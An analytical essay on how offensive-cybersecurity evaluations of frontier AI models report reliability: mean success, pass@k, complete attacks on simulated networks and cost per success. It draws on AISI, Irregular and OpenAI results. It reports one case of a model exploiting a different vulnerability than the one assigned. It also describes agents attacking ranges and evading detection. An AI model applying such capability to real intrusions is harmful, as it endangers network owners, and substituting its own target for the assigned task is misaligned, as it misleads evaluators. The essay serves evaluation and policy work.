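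The expected cost per success on CyScenarioBench fell by a factor of 2.7, close to the factor by which the average success rate rose. Most of the saving therefore probably came from fewer failed runs per success, not from cheaper runs. This inference is rough because Irregular averages costs over individual challenges.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* draws only cautious conclusions about real attacks from these results. It reports that the model still has limitations in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and advises treating the results as a measure of how well the model can assist with reasoning.

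How later models compare in Irregular's results depends on whether one uses their average or the number of tasks they solved. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 medium and hard "atomic" challenges, which test single skills, at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved only 20 of the 22, although its average was at least as high as Sol's in every category.

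| Category of atomic challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol, first post | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra post | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra's two unsolved challenges must both be in evasion, because it succeeded every time in the other categories. Someone who needs to evade detection might therefore do better with Sol, despite Astra's higher averages. But Sol's averages differ by four to six points between the two posts. Astra's 52% on evasion would be a decline from the earlier 56%, so these results can't show which model is better at evasion.

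Astra's improvement on CyScenarioBench is much clearer. It averaged 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. In the Sol post, Irregular reports "best-harness" rates for this test, which are the rates with whichever agent program worked best. These are worst-case scores across set-ups, and they can rise as testers try more programs.

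### The 32-step network range

AISI has also built ranges, including a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it has four subnets and around 20 hosts. The agent starts without credentials and has to reach a protected database. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the number of complete attacks with the full budget of up to 100 million tokens per run, along with intervals calculated from those counts.

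| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's card | April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, as AISI later reported it | After the card | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
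| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The May result comes from Shah (2026), who quotes AISI in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It is twice the April figure for Mythos Preview, but if both versions had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their results would differ by at least three successes in ten about 26% of the time. The interval for Mythos Preview's first result runs from 7% to 65%, which is wide enough to affect how dangerous the model appears. An actor making ten attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success if the true rate were 7%, and would almost certainly succeed at least once if it were 65%.

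AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which includes progress made in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three complete attacks.

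Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% chance of completing the range would require a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. The complete-attack rate is therefore a sensitive measure for strong models, but it can't distinguish between weaker models that always fail at some step.

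AISI bases its judgements on whether a model can succeed at all rather than on how often it does. After GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, AISI told OpenAI that the model may be able to attack small company networks with weak security once someone has gained access. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview after three successes. In both cases, it warned that the test ranges lack defences that real networks often have.

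### How the token budget changes the result

For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps against tokens used. The strongest models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would go further with more. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's curve levels off early, while the newest models' curves rise steeply after one million tokens. A limit of one million tokens would therefore have hidden much of the difference between them.

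*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from the same range to study how results change with compute. It describes five independent runs, each with a large token budget, and continuous scoring across nine milestones. An evaluator can therefore see how much progress extra tokens bring, which a single success rate at a fixed limit would not show.

AISI's chart also shades the area between each model's best and worst runs. This area will usually be narrower with fewer runs, even if the model hasn't become more consistent. For Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, there are 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that.

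A larger budget also lets the agent recover from more mistakes. AISI doesn't penalise actions that would set off security alerts, so a successful run may contain many failed steps. In a monitored network, any of those failures could end the attack. The p from such runs therefore counts successes that relied on retries a real intruder might not get.

### Scoring rules in the GPT-6 Astra card

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because recent models had saturated them. The automated cyber tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card also don't include the 16-trial ranges. The new tests include SRE-Bench, scored by pass@1 and pass@4, and several tests of exploit writing.

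ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The grader checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses. If any attempt shows that last capability, the model gets full credit for the vulnerability. Otherwise, its score is the number of different capabilities it showed across all five attempts, divided by 16. Two attempts that each show four capabilities can earn 8/16 if none overlap, so the score can be higher than any single attempt would earn.

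OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This means Astra exploited each vulnerability in at least one attempt, which could happen with a mean success rate as low as 20%. The high score may also partly reflect memory. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, but recalled a different known vulnerability and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

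ExploitGym has 869 challenges and a stricter rule. An exploit counts only if it runs code on the target and a judging agent confirms that it used the intended vulnerability. Partial progress gets no credit. OpenAI plots the success rate against output tokens. The table shows how much one successful run can contribute under some of these rules when every other run fails.

| Test | Published summary | Runs per task | Score for a task with one success |
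|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges | Pass@12 | 16 | 0.75, or 1 if OpenAI picked the best 12 runs |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI ran it | Pass@1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | Solved at least once | 16 | 1 |
| AISI's expert tasks | Pass@1 and pass@5 | 5, with up to 50 million tokens each | 0.2 for pass@1, 1 for pass@5 |
| The Last Ones | Complete attacks and average steps | 10 for most recent models, with up to 100 million tokens each | 0.1 for complete attacks |
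| ExploitBench | Pooled capabilities | 5 | 1 if the run achieved the final goal |

OpenAI's experts also supervised long searches for unknown vulnerabilities, without giving Astra ideas or directing its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it developed a working exploit for an operating system within 12 hours.

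These results show that Astra can do the tasks, but they aren't estimates of p. Each search could use up to 64 subagents, so a single attempt may contain many parallel attempts at smaller problems. An actor who can run only one agent can't assume the same chance of success per attempt.

### Success in every completed run

AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

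In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The 95% intervals for the true success rate are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's observed success rate to 92%, but excluding it is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with the model.

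The mean, pass@k and pass-all-k estimates are all 100% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, so only cost and time distinguish them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* leads with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. This headline can make the result look faster and cheaper than the median, which the article also gives. The fastest run is a poor guide to how much an attacker should expect to spend. Even the median may be too low, because the expected cost per success depends on the mean, which a few very expensive runs could raise.

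In all 23 successes, a mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer network. More runs would have given a more precise estimate of p for that starting position, but wouldn't have shown how often the models could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

AISI believes the models can probably do more than these tests showed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes it calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better agent programs or larger budgets could improve performance. But the range had no human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened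 organisation. Both statements are consistent with a 100% success rate on this range.

### Do safety thresholds require reliability?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition specifies a number of attempts, a cost or a success rate, since "many" refers to how many systems a model can exploit, not how often it succeeds against each.

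OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be below the Critical level after extensive searches produced no working exploit of critical severity in standard software configurations. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached that level, based partly on its successful browser and operating-system exploits. OpenAI didn't first need to show that Astra could repeat these successes at a particular rate.

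Irregular saw no successful Astra attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. These results don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because the targets and computing budgets may have differed. But they show that a decision can depend on what counts as "hardened" and how long the evaluator searches, and the threshold defines neither precisely.

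OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for some biological tests. Its indicative threshold for answering questions about failed laboratory procedures is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48.4%. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the threshold is 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. These thresholds apply to test scores and don't specify how often a model must succeed at a complete harmful task.

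The strongest reason not to require a minimum success rate is that a model may already be useful to a patient actor before its attacks are reliable, so waiting for reliability could delay protection. A fixed rate would also need to account for different actors, since 5% may be enough for someone working offline but far too low for someone attacking a monitored network.

The number of attempts matters most when a developer wants to rule out a capability. If a model has a 1% chance of success per trial, 16 trials will miss the capability 85% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would take 299 trials, or about $128,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. If a definition doesn't state the number of trials and a budget, two developers could apply it to equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions because one tested for longer.

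### The mean alone or results for every task

There is a good case for publishing only the mean success rate. The mean is fairly precise and easy to compare, and it doesn't rise just because a developer makes more attempts. Cost figures, by contrast, may be out of date within months.

Publishing results for individual tasks can also create a security risk. OpenAI and Irregular withhold the names of software with newly discovered vulnerabilities because the developers may not have fixed them yet. A list of which targets a model could exploit, and how cheaply, would help attackers decide which to attack.

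Very different results can produce the same mean. GPT-5.5's average of 26% on CyScenarioBench could come from a success rate of about 41% on each of the seven solved challenges, or from solving two every time and the other five about 17% of the time. The first pattern would give a pass@5 of about 59% and a pass-all-5 of less than 1%, while the second would give about 46% and 18%. The first would suit an actor who can try many targets repeatedly, and the second would suit one who needs those two attacks to work on the first attempt.

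Publishing the number of successes and runs for each task would let readers distinguish these cases and calculate whichever summary suits their question. They could estimate pass@k and pass-all-k for any k up to the number of runs, without modelling how p varies. Total tokens, including those from failed runs, would let them estimate the cost per success at current prices. Evaluators would still need to state the limits on each run and explain how the grader works.

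The security risk doesn't justify leaving this information out of every evaluation. OpenAI already describes each of its 15 ranges in the GPT-5.5 card, so replacing "PASS" with "3 of 16" would give an attacker little new information. For unknown vulnerabilities in real products, an evaluator could replace the names with numbers, or delay the details until the makers have released fixes. Some tasks may be too sensitive even for these measures, but their results could remain available to government testers.
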